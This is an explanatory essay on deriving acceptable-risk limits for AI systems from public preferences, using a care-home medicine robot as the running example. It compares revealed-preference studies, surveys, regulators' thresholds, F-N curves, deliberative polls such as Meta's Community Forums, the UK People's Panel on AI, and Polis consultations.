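Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit. The two new curves cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk can't be 1,000 at every level of benefit.

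The benefits were also hard to measure. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while another method that Otway and Cohen tried gave at most $100. Under the cube law, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk of electricity by a factor of 1,000.

Accident records also don't show whether people accepted a risk, didn't know about it, or couldn't avoid it. Care-home residents often fall, and Starr's reasoning would imply that they chose the current rate of falls.

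### Asking people directly

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they asked people how much risk they would accept. They surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online with 83 US residents in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

Participants considered 30 activities and technologies and marked each as too risky, acceptable, or safe enough that it could be riskier. Anyone who chose "too risky" then completed the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer." The instructions, which matched those from 1978, called the task "difficult, if not impossible." Some participants had first judged the risks of every item, and others had first judged the benefits. Here are some of the average answers:

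| | Times safer, after judging risks | Times safer, after judging benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Police work | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Nuclear power | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Handguns | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Commercial aviation | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A figure below 1 means people would accept more risk than they do now. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list, but on average wanted almost no change. This may be because the averages are geometric means. If one person wants handguns to be 100 times safer and another would accept 100 times the risk, the geometric mean of their answers is 1.

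Participants agreed less about acceptable risk than about benefits or current risks. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.50 on benefits, 0.37 on current risks, and 0.21 to 0.28 on how much safer things should be. Averaging such answers may produce a limit that few people want.

The answers also depend on how dangerous people think something already is. Suppose a resident believes that robots cause eight injuries per 10,000 robot-years and asks for them to be four times safer. She has two injuries in mind, but if the true figure is four, an engineer who applies her answer will set the limit at one.

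*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that surveys of this kind consistently find that people consider most current risks too high. The surveys also support Starr's view that people tolerate more risk from beneficial activities. But whether people choose a risk is only one of several things that affect how acceptable they find it. Others include how familiar the risk is, whether people can control it, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and whether the people who bear it also get the benefits. For example, a resident who declines the robot's deliveries still has to share the hallway with it.

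### Choosing between robots

In a stated-choice survey, people choose between options that differ in several ways, without having to name a limit on the risk they would accept. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used a common version, the discrete choice experiment, to study which ethical principles people prioritize in AI systems. The method assumes that people pick the option they value most overall, so repeated choices show how much weight they give each feature.

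For example, suppose residents split evenly between two robots. One takes 25 minutes to deliver medicine and causes one injury per 10,000 robot-years, while the other takes 15 minutes and causes three. A typical resident would then accept two more injuries per 10,000 robot-years to get medicine ten minutes sooner, or one more for every five minutes saved.

That is an exchange rate, and getting a limit from it requires an option without a robot. If a nurse takes 40 minutes and injures nobody, a 15-minute robot saves 25 minutes, which is worth five injuries per 10,000 robot-years. Residents should therefore split evenly between the nurse and a robot that causes that many injuries, and most would prefer the nurse if it caused more.

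This assumes that residents care only about time and injuries and that the exchange rate stays the same. It also makes the limit depend on the alternative, so the home could make a more dangerous robot acceptable by making its own service worse. If it cut its night staff and the nurse took an hour, the acceptable number would rise from five to nine.

### Limits set by regulators

Other industries don't usually leave this choice to the companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its general limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

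| One person's risk of death per year | HSE's position |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable in all but exceptional cases |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE allows workers ten times the risk it allows members of the public, a much smaller gap than Starr's factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks.

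In the middle band, a company must keep making its system safer until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The care home's formula doesn't require this, so a supplier whose robot just meets the threshold has complied even if a $20 bumper would halve the injuries.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that society has not agreed on risk thresholds for AI, and that AI companies are setting their own instead. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy, a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Companies could at least ask the public what risks are acceptable, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety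 Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0 percent for consultation because it found no evidence that the developer had done so or had sought regulators' guidance on the question.

### Many small accidents or one large one

A limit on each robot's risk doesn't restrict how many people get hurt at once. If the 50,000 robots fail separately, a limit of one injury in 10,000 robot-years allows about five injuries a year. If the only danger is instead a faulty software update, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making every robot injure someone on the same day, each robot still meets its limit and the average is still five injuries a year. But in most centuries nobody would be hurt, and if the faulty update did happen, 50,000 people would be hurt in one day.

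Engineers tell such cases apart with F-N curves, the societal risk curves that ARIA asked about in its call for proposals. N is a number of deaths, and F is how often accidents kill N or more people.

Here is an F-N curve in numbers for an imaginary network of medicine robots, which could kill through dosing errors as well as collisions. All the figures are for 100,000 years of operation:

| Deaths (N) | Accidents that kill exactly N | Accidents that kill N or more | Limit for N or more |
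|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Dividing the third column by 100,000 gives F, the yearly frequency. The network is within the limit for accidents that kill at least 1, 10 or 100 people, but exceeds it for those that kill at least 50. Making collisions rarer wouldn't fix this, because they kill one person at a time.

The limit starts from an HSE criterion for industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people shouldn't happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based that figure on the risk society had been prepared to tolerate from industry at Canvey Island, on the Thames, so it is a revealed preference. The other limits follow a common convention that accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites was stricter and required accidents ten times as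 deadly to be 100 times as rare.

The choice between those two conventions is a moral one. Slovic and colleagues describe proposals to measure the social cost of an accident that kills N people as Nᵃ, with a greater than 1. If a is 2, one accident that kills ten people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each. Weighting large accidents this heavily would direct safety spending toward them and leave people more exposed to small ones. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asks whether officials already overreact to potential disasters and neglect risks such as driving and smoking, given that most premature deaths don't happen in disasters.

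Slovic and colleagues doubt that any formula based only on deaths can work. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately and probably caused few or no later deaths, but it transformed the nuclear industry. They suggest that people also react to what an accident reveals about future dangers. If a robot breaks a resident's wrist because of a fault that every other robot shares, people have good reason to worry about further injuries.

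### Self-driving cars and human drivers

The obvious comparison for a self-driving car is a human driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people. Each person judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable, either for self-driving cars or for human-driven ones. The researchers then calculated how the share of people who accepted a risk changed with its frequency.

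Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for the same share of people to accept them. However, half the respondents wanted them to be about 100 times as safe as current traffic. The lower figure is the safety needed to match the current acceptance of human drivers, whom people may tolerate without being happy about the risk.

A care home would face the same choice if it compared the robot with a nurse. If residents judge robots the way Liu's respondents judged cars, most would want the robot to be safer than a nurse, even though the supplier might think "as safe as a nurse" is reasonable.

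### Surveys about advanced AI

Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94 percent of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial flights, which have a risk of death of about 1 in 30 million per flight.

It isn't obvious what should count as a "flight" for an AI system. The 50,000 care-home robots could kill about 61 people a year and still match aviation if each delivery counts as a flight, but only one person every 600 years if each robot-year does.

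In the same survey, half the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Assuming that anyone who accepts a 1 percent risk would also accept a smaller one, the median limit for that trade is about 1 percent. In answer to another question, 80 percent said they would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. They may still find 0.5 percent unacceptable, since they were only choosing it over a higher risk.

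The 4,000 in Noetel's title is based on a comparison of average risks, which equates experts' estimates of AI risk with five airliner crashes a day. Unlike this average, an F-N curve would distinguish plane crashes, which kill people in most years, from an AI catastrophe, which might never happen or might kill millions at once.

Other surveys measure attitudes that don't translate into a limit. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. That demand is closer to a formal requirement than most public concerns, but "guaranteed" raises the same problem as "never," because switches sometimes fail. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked respondents to rate the risks of AI legal help on five-point scales, and the average severity rating was 3.02, which can't be converted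 into a probability.

People's estimates of a risk also differ from the risk they would accept. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. Someone who expects a 15 percent risk may still think that risk is far too high.

Economists have tried to calculate a risk limit without a survey. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of disaster a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. But someone has to decide how much the planner values future lives, and people disagree about that.

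### The same risk in different words

The limit of one injury in 10,000 robot-years could appear in a survey in either of these forms:

1. Would you accept a robot with a 0.01 percent chance of injuring someone each year?
2. Would you accept 50,000 robots that injure about five people a year?

Both questions describe the same risk, because 50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5. But the first makes injury sound very unlikely, and the second makes it sound certain, which it nearly is. If the robots fail independently, a year with no injuries would happen only about once in 150 years.

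People probably wouldn't give the same answer when a risk is stated as a percentage as when it is stated as a count. In a study by Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000), clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they read that patients like him had a 20 percent chance of committing violence, 21 percent refused. When they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would do so, 41 percent refused. The researchers suggested that counts make readers picture people committing violence, while a percentage remains abstract.

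People also tend to focus on the number of victims and overlook the number of people at risk, a habit psychologists call denominator neglect. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that participants rated a disease as riskier if it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than if it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is almost twice as high. This suggests that "five people a year" would alarm many respondents whether the fleet had 50,000 robots or 500,000.

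Two fractions with the same value can seem different. In experiments on medical risks, Stefania Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that people judged a probability written as "1 in X" to be larger than the same probability written with a bigger first number. "1 injury in 10,000 robot-years" may therefore sound worse than "5 injuries in 50,000 robot-years."

Very small probabilities are also hard to compare. In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) write that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times larger. Specialists can miss errors too. Khlaaf and Myers West quote a passage from Starr that equates a yearly risk of 10⁻⁸ with 0.1 deaths per million people, which is actually 10⁻⁷. A similar mistake in the care home's formula would make the limit wrong by a factor of ten, and a resident reading it would be unlikely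 to notice.

Some differences between the two answers are justified, however. A resident may answer the first question with her own hallway in mind and the second as a citizen thinking about strangers in thousands of homes. She may reasonably accept a small risk for herself and still want the supplier to prevent five injuries a year. Researchers could ask both questions, show people where their answers conflict, and let them reconsider. Deliberating with other people might also make their answers more stable.

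### Limits without numbers

Some newer methods are designed to avoid asking people for a number. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) shows how software could search for a deployment that everyone accepts, using only their yes-or-no verdicts. A deployment can be a mixture, such as one robot for some deliveries and another for the rest.

Their paper includes an example with three people and three options, which could just as well be about a care home. Each person privately scores the options from 0 to 1 and accepts a mixture if its average score reaches their minimum:

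| | Fast robot | Slow robot | Nurse | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident in pain | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Resident with a walker | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Resident who likes company | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

No single option satisfies all three. But if the fast robot makes 25 percent of deliveries, the slow robot 60 percent and the nurse 15 percent, the average scores are 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, and everyone accepts the mix.

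The software has no access to these scores. It first asks the resident in pain about each option separately, and she accepts both robots but rejects the nurse. It then asks about mixtures of the nurse and the fast robot, narrowing the range each time, until it finds that she accepts any mixture in which the fast robot makes at least half the deliveries. A few such turning points are enough to work out every mixture she would accept. The software looks for another person's limits only if that person rejects its current proposal. It can also establish that no mixture satisfies everyone, in which case the home needs a new option, such as a robot with softer edges.

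Choo and colleagues assume that people never give a wrong verdict and that they judge a mixture by its average. Neither assumption may hold for residents. Someone who is terrified of the fast robot may object to meeting it at all, however good the average is. Residents would also have to judge small probabilities again, for example when deciding whether the fast robot may make one delivery in 1,000. And since everyone must accept the result, one resident can block every proposal.

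The model from Dong and colleagues doesn't require unanimity. A care home could use it by describing several robots, from slow and gentle to fast and risky, and asking each resident to draw a line between the acceptable and unacceptable ones. Forty residents might answer like this:

| Robot | Injuries per 10,000 robot-years | Residents who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 |
| B | 3 | 36 |
| C | 10 | 22 |
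| D | 30 | 9 |

The home can read an injury limit from the table without anyone having to name one. The limit is three injuries per 10,000 robot-years if a robot needs the support of 90 percent of residents, and ten if it needs only a majority. Dong and colleagues leave the required level of support to whoever uses the method, so the home has to agree on it before anyone sees the results.

A majority can also override a minority that shares a serious objection. Dong and colleagues tested their methods on data about who should get a kidney transplant. In 37 of 60 sets of possible recipients, simple majority approval allowed at least one choice that a united minority should have been able to block under the paper's standard for protecting minorities.

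In the kidney data, the researchers had to calculate each person's line from the weight that person gave to features of the recipients. In two other datasets, on political candidates and AI responses to ethical prompts, people marked for themselves which options they accepted, but some rejected an option that they rated above one they accepted. A care home could check for this during the survey and ask the resident which of her two answers she meant.

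## Field reports from randomly selected panels

Most survey respondents answer without hearing from anyone who disagrees with them. Some researchers, governments and companies instead bring together a randomly selected group and give its members information and time to talk before asking what they think. A robot supplier serving 50,000 homes with 40 residents each couldn't hold a meeting for all two million people who live with its robots, so it would have to choose some of them. Choosing by lot, which political scientists call sortition, makes it harder to favor the people most likely to agree with it.

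### Panels and deliberative polls

Organizers of a sortition panel typically invite many randomly chosen households, then hold a second lottery among the people who reply so that the group matches the population in age, gender, region and other traits. Members question experts, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and write recommendations in their own words. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries follow this model. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney et al., 2026) counts more than 1,000 of them worldwide and describes them as slow, expensive and hard to scale.

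A deliberative poll is closer to an experiment. The organizers write a list of proposals and survey a sample of people about them. Participants then read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in moderated small groups, and agree on questions for experts who hold competing views. Afterward they take the survey again.

A panel's report shows what a group of ordinary people could agree on once they had learned about a subject. It doesn't show how much the learning changed their minds, or whether another group would have agreed on the same things. The two surveys in a deliberative poll do measure change, but people might have changed their minds because of that month's news, or because the first survey got them thinking. To rule these out, the organizers need a control group that takes both surveys and skips everything in between.

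### Meta's Community Forum

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls on AI, most of them with technology companies. The best documented is Meta's Community Forum of October 2023, a weekend of online discussions about how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in four countries, plus a control group of 1,108. Software moderated the small groups by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet people to talk and intervening if someone was rude.

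Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). To estimate the effect of taking part, the researchers calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Its average rating among US participants fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The rating also fell in the control group, from 5.14 to 4.77, so more than a third of the drop would probably have happened without the forum. The forum's estimated effect was a drop of about 0.6 points.

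These were the largest effects in each country:

| Country | Participants | Controls | Proposal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 362 | Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15 |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organizations | +1.01 |
| Spain | 414 | 272 | Use past conversations if users know and can delete them | +0.99 |
| United States | 393 | 238 | Use past conversations without telling the user | −0.60 |

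Across 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 effects were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Chang and colleagues argue that the opinions that didn't change matter too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That's fair, although an ordinary survey would have found the same opinions for much less money.

Deliberation sometimes moved people away from a rule that a computer could check. Support for having a chatbot identify itself in every reply fell from 34 to 19 percent in the US and from 22 to 6 percent in Spain. Many participants preferred periodic reminders. That requirement is harder to formalize than one for every reply because it needs a specific interval, and the survey's example, "every few questions," doesn't give one.

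The samples were less random than "randomly selected" suggests. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its panels, which people join by choice, and fewer than one in ten took part. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this weighting can't correct for differences in people's willingness to spend a weekend discussing AI. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

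The control group isn't a perfect comparison either. Its members had also said they were interested, but 74 percent of them finished the study, compared with 39 percent of the people invited to deliberate. In Germany, the two groups' views differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before deliberation. The largest German effect was on one of these proposals. Participants' support for national sources rose from 5.3 to about 5.8, while the control group's fell from 6.0 to 5.5, so the control group's decline accounted for more than half of the effect.

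### Agents, glasses and a state law

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for people. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey who considered 19 proposals, and a control group of about 1,000 people. Participants wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to let users choose what the agents remember.

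A forum in November 2025 asked 319 Americans about glasses with built-in AI. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), support for capturing images or sound only when the wearer directs it rose from 72.5 to 85.5 percent after deliberation. Opposition to glasses that automatically choose what to capture rose by 18 points, but support for them fell by only about two. Most of the new opponents had apparently been undecided, so deliberation seems to have helped more people form a view than reverse one.

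The same month, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents for Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, with 503 participants in the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalizing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred that it ask about their culture instead of guessing from their location. Both summaries give the direction of opinion without percentages or a comparison with controls, so they are much less useful to a designer than the 2023 report.

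In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also held a deliberation about an existing law, Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that help make decisions about people. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that build and use it. Starting from a statute may help move toward formal rules, since its drafters have already had to specify which duties each party has to the others.

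### The People's Panel on AI

The UK's People's Panel on AI was much smaller and freer. It met over four days in November 2023, alongside the government's AI Safety Summit and a series of public events called the AI Fringe. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, write that the Sortition Foundation randomly selected 11 people to reflect the country's diversity in age, gender, ethnicity, region, deprivation and familiarity with AI. The members included retired engineers, carers and tearoom owners. They attended talks, questioned experts, tried AI tools, and spent the last morning writing recommendations.

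*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists all seven of the panel's recommendations. The panel called for a global governing body for AI, a UK system of governance centred on citizens, public education, and training for people whose jobs change. It also wanted a continuing national conversation, a vision of AI that serves human needs, and transparency "at all times."

Tennison and Davies, whose organization convened the panel, say that members arrived afraid of AI and became more hopeful as they learned what it couldn't do. That may well be true, but it is their impression, and there was no control group. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023* acknowledges that members didn't agree on everything and that no single group can speak for the whole public.

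### Turning a recommendation into rules

The panel's recommendation about transparency is the easiest of the seven to formalize because it comes with an example, a "black box flight recorder" for AI models. The record would keep companies' intellectual property confidential but "can be shared openly when things go wrong."

For the care-home robot, a first attempt might have four rules:

1. □(action → ◇≤1 second recorded)
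2. □(recorded → □≤5 years intact)
3. □(incident → ◇≤72 hours published)
4. □(published → ¬secret)

The robot records each action within a second, and the record stays intact for five years. The supplier publishes the record within 72 hours of an incident, and nothing it publishes contains a trade secret. To get this far, someone has to deal with at least 14 matters that the panel left open:

| | Left open by the panel | Choice made here |
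|---|---|---|
| Terms | Which "stakeholders" must keep a record | The robot's supplier |
| | What to record | Movements, deliveries and instructions, but no sound or video |
| | What "things go wrong" covers | Injuries, and medicine given to the wrong person |
| | Who decides that something went wrong | A nurse who doesn't work for the supplier |
| | Whether "can be shared" means "may" or "must" | Must |
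| | Who gets to see the record | Anyone |
| | What counts as intellectual property | The robot's software |
| Thresholds | How soon to record an action | 1 second |
| | How long to keep the record | 5 years |
| | How soon to share it | 72 hours |
| | How often the recorder may fail | Never |
| Exceptions | Residents' medical privacy | None yet |
| | A police request to delay publication | None yet |
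| | A trade secret that explains the accident | Unresolved |

Some of these choices are bad. Without an exception for medical privacy, the supplier would have to publish residents' prescriptions. A "never" rule is as unrealistic for a recorder as it was for injuries, so it needs a probability threshold.

The last row is a real conflict. If the robot hits someone because of a flaw in its secret navigation software, and the record reveals the flaw, rule 3 requires the supplier to publish the record and rule 4 forbids it. The panel's sentence doesn't specify whether openness or secrecy takes priority, though it sounds like a sensible compromise between them.

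Rule 2 has a different problem because the trace that a computer would check is the record itself. If the supplier deletes the moment of the collision, a checker given only the edited record may find nothing wrong. Someone independent would have to keep a second copy.

Even the panel's meaning is uncertain, because the Royal Academy of Engineering's chapter on the panel describes the recorder in two ways. The recommendation says that the record can be shared openly when things go wrong, but elsewhere the chapter says that it would be available to investigators and inquiries when that is in the public interest. If a robot broke a resident's hip and a newspaper asked for the record, the newspaper would seem to get it only under the first version. The 11 members could have resolved this quickly if someone had asked them about such a case.

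So the panel got through the first step of the path from concern to approved rule, stating what it wanted, and left nearly all of the other steps to someone else. A deliberative poll can get further. The winning proposal about the glasses, to capture only when the wearer directs it, is almost a formula already:

□(capture → directed)

The formula still has gaps. Some participants liked the idea of glasses that turn themselves on in an emergency, which the formula forbids unless "directed" includes standing instructions. Participants also didn't have to make their answers consistent. The winning proposal, which 85.5 percent supported, let wearers control when the glasses process their surroundings. Another, which 46 percent supported, had the glasses work out what to capture and then ask permission. Those figures add up to 131.5 percent, so at least 31 percent of participants supported both.

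### Who writes the questions and the briefing

Poll results are closer to specifications mainly because the organizers write the sentences, which gives whoever commissions the poll a lot of power. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose and outcome of deliberations that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A company may have no interest in asking whether people want its product at all. The robot's supplier could ask residents to choose between a 30-minute limit and a 45-minute one without mentioning that the home could hire another nurse.

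The glasses forum shows how wording can unintentionally narrow a question. All three proposals about capture were written from the wearer's point of view, with phrases such as "my environment." Participants worried about bystanders who might not want to be filmed, but the winning proposal doesn't protect them, since glasses that film anyone the wearer points them at could still satisfy it.

Petit and Oleart (2026) make a more serious accusation in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They observed two citizens' panels, including one on AI that Belgium held over three weekends in 2024 during its presidency of the EU Council. They argue that the panels gave a democratic appearance to policies that large technology companies had already shaped, partly through presentations that resembled a trade show. They also object that such panels sideline unions, parties and campaign groups, which are better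 placed to challenge the agenda.

Their evidence is two cases and their own observations. They acknowledge that citizens may agree with existing policy for good reasons, and nobody ran a second panel with a different agenda to see whether its conclusions differed. Participants in Meta's forums also rejected some options that would have suited a company, such as using people's conversations without telling them, but this shows only that people can reject a proposal put to them. Organizers could go further by letting participants add their own proposals and including these in the final survey.

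Briefings can steer people too. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation, by 1 to 12 points. They may have learned how useful AI can be, or the materials may have been too favorable. A control group can't settle this, because it gets neither the briefing nor the discussion.

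The lab's main safeguards are an advisory committee that vets the materials and experts who disagree in front of the participants. There is some sign that these work, since in 2023 agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both Spain and the US, which promotional materials would not be expected to produce. A better test would be to have the company's critics brief half the participants. If both halves ended up with similar views, that would suggest the briefing matters less than people fear.

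### Small panels and ignored results

If one person in 20 has a particular concern, a random panel of 11 has a 57 percent chance (0.95¹¹) of including nobody who has it. For a panel of 52, the size of the Colorado group, the chance is 7 percent. Balancing a panel by age and region helps only with concerns that vary by age and region. Small panels also make percentages unreliable. If half of the Colorado group supported a proposal, the true figure for the state could be from about 36 to 64 percent, even if the sample were perfectly random.

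Whether this matters depends on what the panel is for. To set a threshold, the supplier needs to know how many people accept each level of risk, and a panel of 11 is too small to show that. But a single panelist can point out that she takes her hearing aids out at night and won't hear the robot. The supplier could use a panel to collect exceptions like this and then a larger survey to set the thresholds.

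Results also go out of date, which could easily happen while a robot is still in service. Before deliberating, about 50 percent of US participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38 percent of a new sample in 2025.

Finally, whoever commissions a panel can ignore it. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the company wanted public feedback to "complement" what it hears from experts and others, which doesn't commit it to any specific action. When the People's Panel presented its seven recommendations, the deputy chief executive of TechUK, an industry association, called the event the most important of the week. The remarks Davies quotes include no promise to act on any of them.

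Making a panel's results binding has critics. Petit and Oleart cite the political philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that empowering a few randomly chosen people requires everyone else to defer to them blindly. As a milder option, the body that commissions the panel could promise in advance to answer each recommendation publicly, with either a rule or a reason for refusing.

Formal rules would make such a promise easier to check, because anyone who can read the specification can see whether it includes the flight recorder. A supplier could also break the promise in a new way, by announcing that it had adopted the recommendation while defining "incident" to include only deaths. The people who wrote the recommendation are best placed to object, but their panel has usually disbanded by then. The People's Panel asked to be kept on, and the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly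 key to giving public a voice on AI* supports a similar but larger body, a permanent UK citizens' assembly on AI. A standing group could review the definition of "incident" before the robots arrived.

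## Large online consultations compared with small panels

A panel can spend days on a question, but if it has only 11 members, it will often include no one with an unusual concern. An online consultation can hear from thousands of people, though most will give it only a few minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose large consultations to get the public's help with written rules for their chatbots, and their accounts show how much people's words changed as they were turned into rules.

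### How Polis finds agreement

Anthropic used Polis, an open-source program from 2012. The organizers post a broad question, such as "What should the medicine robot do?" Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to other people's.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the Polis software groups participants with similar opinions. The software counts an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together, and divides them into two to five groups.

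The table shows six residents' votes on four statements. A real conversation needs dozens of people and tens of statements.

| Statement | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 | Room 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot should hurry in the hallways. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.21 |
| The robot should stop whenever someone is near. | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.13 |
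| The robot should stay out of the dining room. | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.38 |
| If a delivery is late, the robot should tell a nurse. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.63 |

The residents differ most about speed, so dividing them into two groups puts rooms 1 to 4 in one and rooms 5 and 6 in the other. The last column is the group-aware consensus score, which multiplies the estimated probability of agreement in each group:

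score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

Each P is (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2). The added numbers keep a handful of votes from producing a probability of 0 or 1. Four of the six residents want the robot to hurry, and four want it to stay out of the dining room. But hurrying scores only 5/6 × 1/4 = 0.21, because the smaller group opposes it, while the dining-room statement scores 3/6 × 3/4 = 0.38. The statement about telling a nurse scores highest, at 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.63.

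Polis became well known through a 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan that drew nearly 2,000 people. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance. Agreement also depended on wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but didn't dispute that taxi service could improve.

A high score shows that every group likes a statement, and people may like it partly because it is vague. The winning statement in the table doesn't define "late", so residents who would call a nurse after ten minutes and residents who would wait an hour can all vote for it.

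### How the software affects the result

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and the median number of votes per participant was 32.5, so many people saw only some of the statements.

The number of groups depends partly on the order in which votes arrive, because Polis updates its earlier grouping instead of starting again. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. The number of groups affects the consensus score, which multiplies one probability for each group. A statement with 90 percent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that this kind of grouping can put some people in a group whose center is far from their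 views.

Polis also decides which statement to show next. It picks at random, but gives each statement a weight:

weight = [(1 − p) × a × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here, a is the estimated probability that someone agrees with the statement, p is the estimated probability that someone passes on it, E measures how well the statement separates the groups, and S is the number of votes so far. The last factor gives new statements a chance to be voted on.

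Suppose a resident writes, "I take my hearing aids out at night, so I won't hear the robot." The first five people to see it don't wear hearing aids, so they pass. That makes a equal to 1/7 and 1 − p equal to 1/7. For a statement that the first five people agreed with, both would be 6/7. If E is the same for both, the popular statement is 36² = 1,296 times as likely to appear next. In a long conversation, most people would leave before the hearing aids came up. (Gelauff found that a coding error made all the weights equal between March 2025 and July 2026, which would have helped this resident.)

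Even if everyone saw the statement, most people would still pass on it, so its consensus score would be low. That is reasonable when the organizers want values that everyone shares, but a robot that one resident can't hear might injure her regardless of how her neighbors vote.

### Anthropic's public constitution

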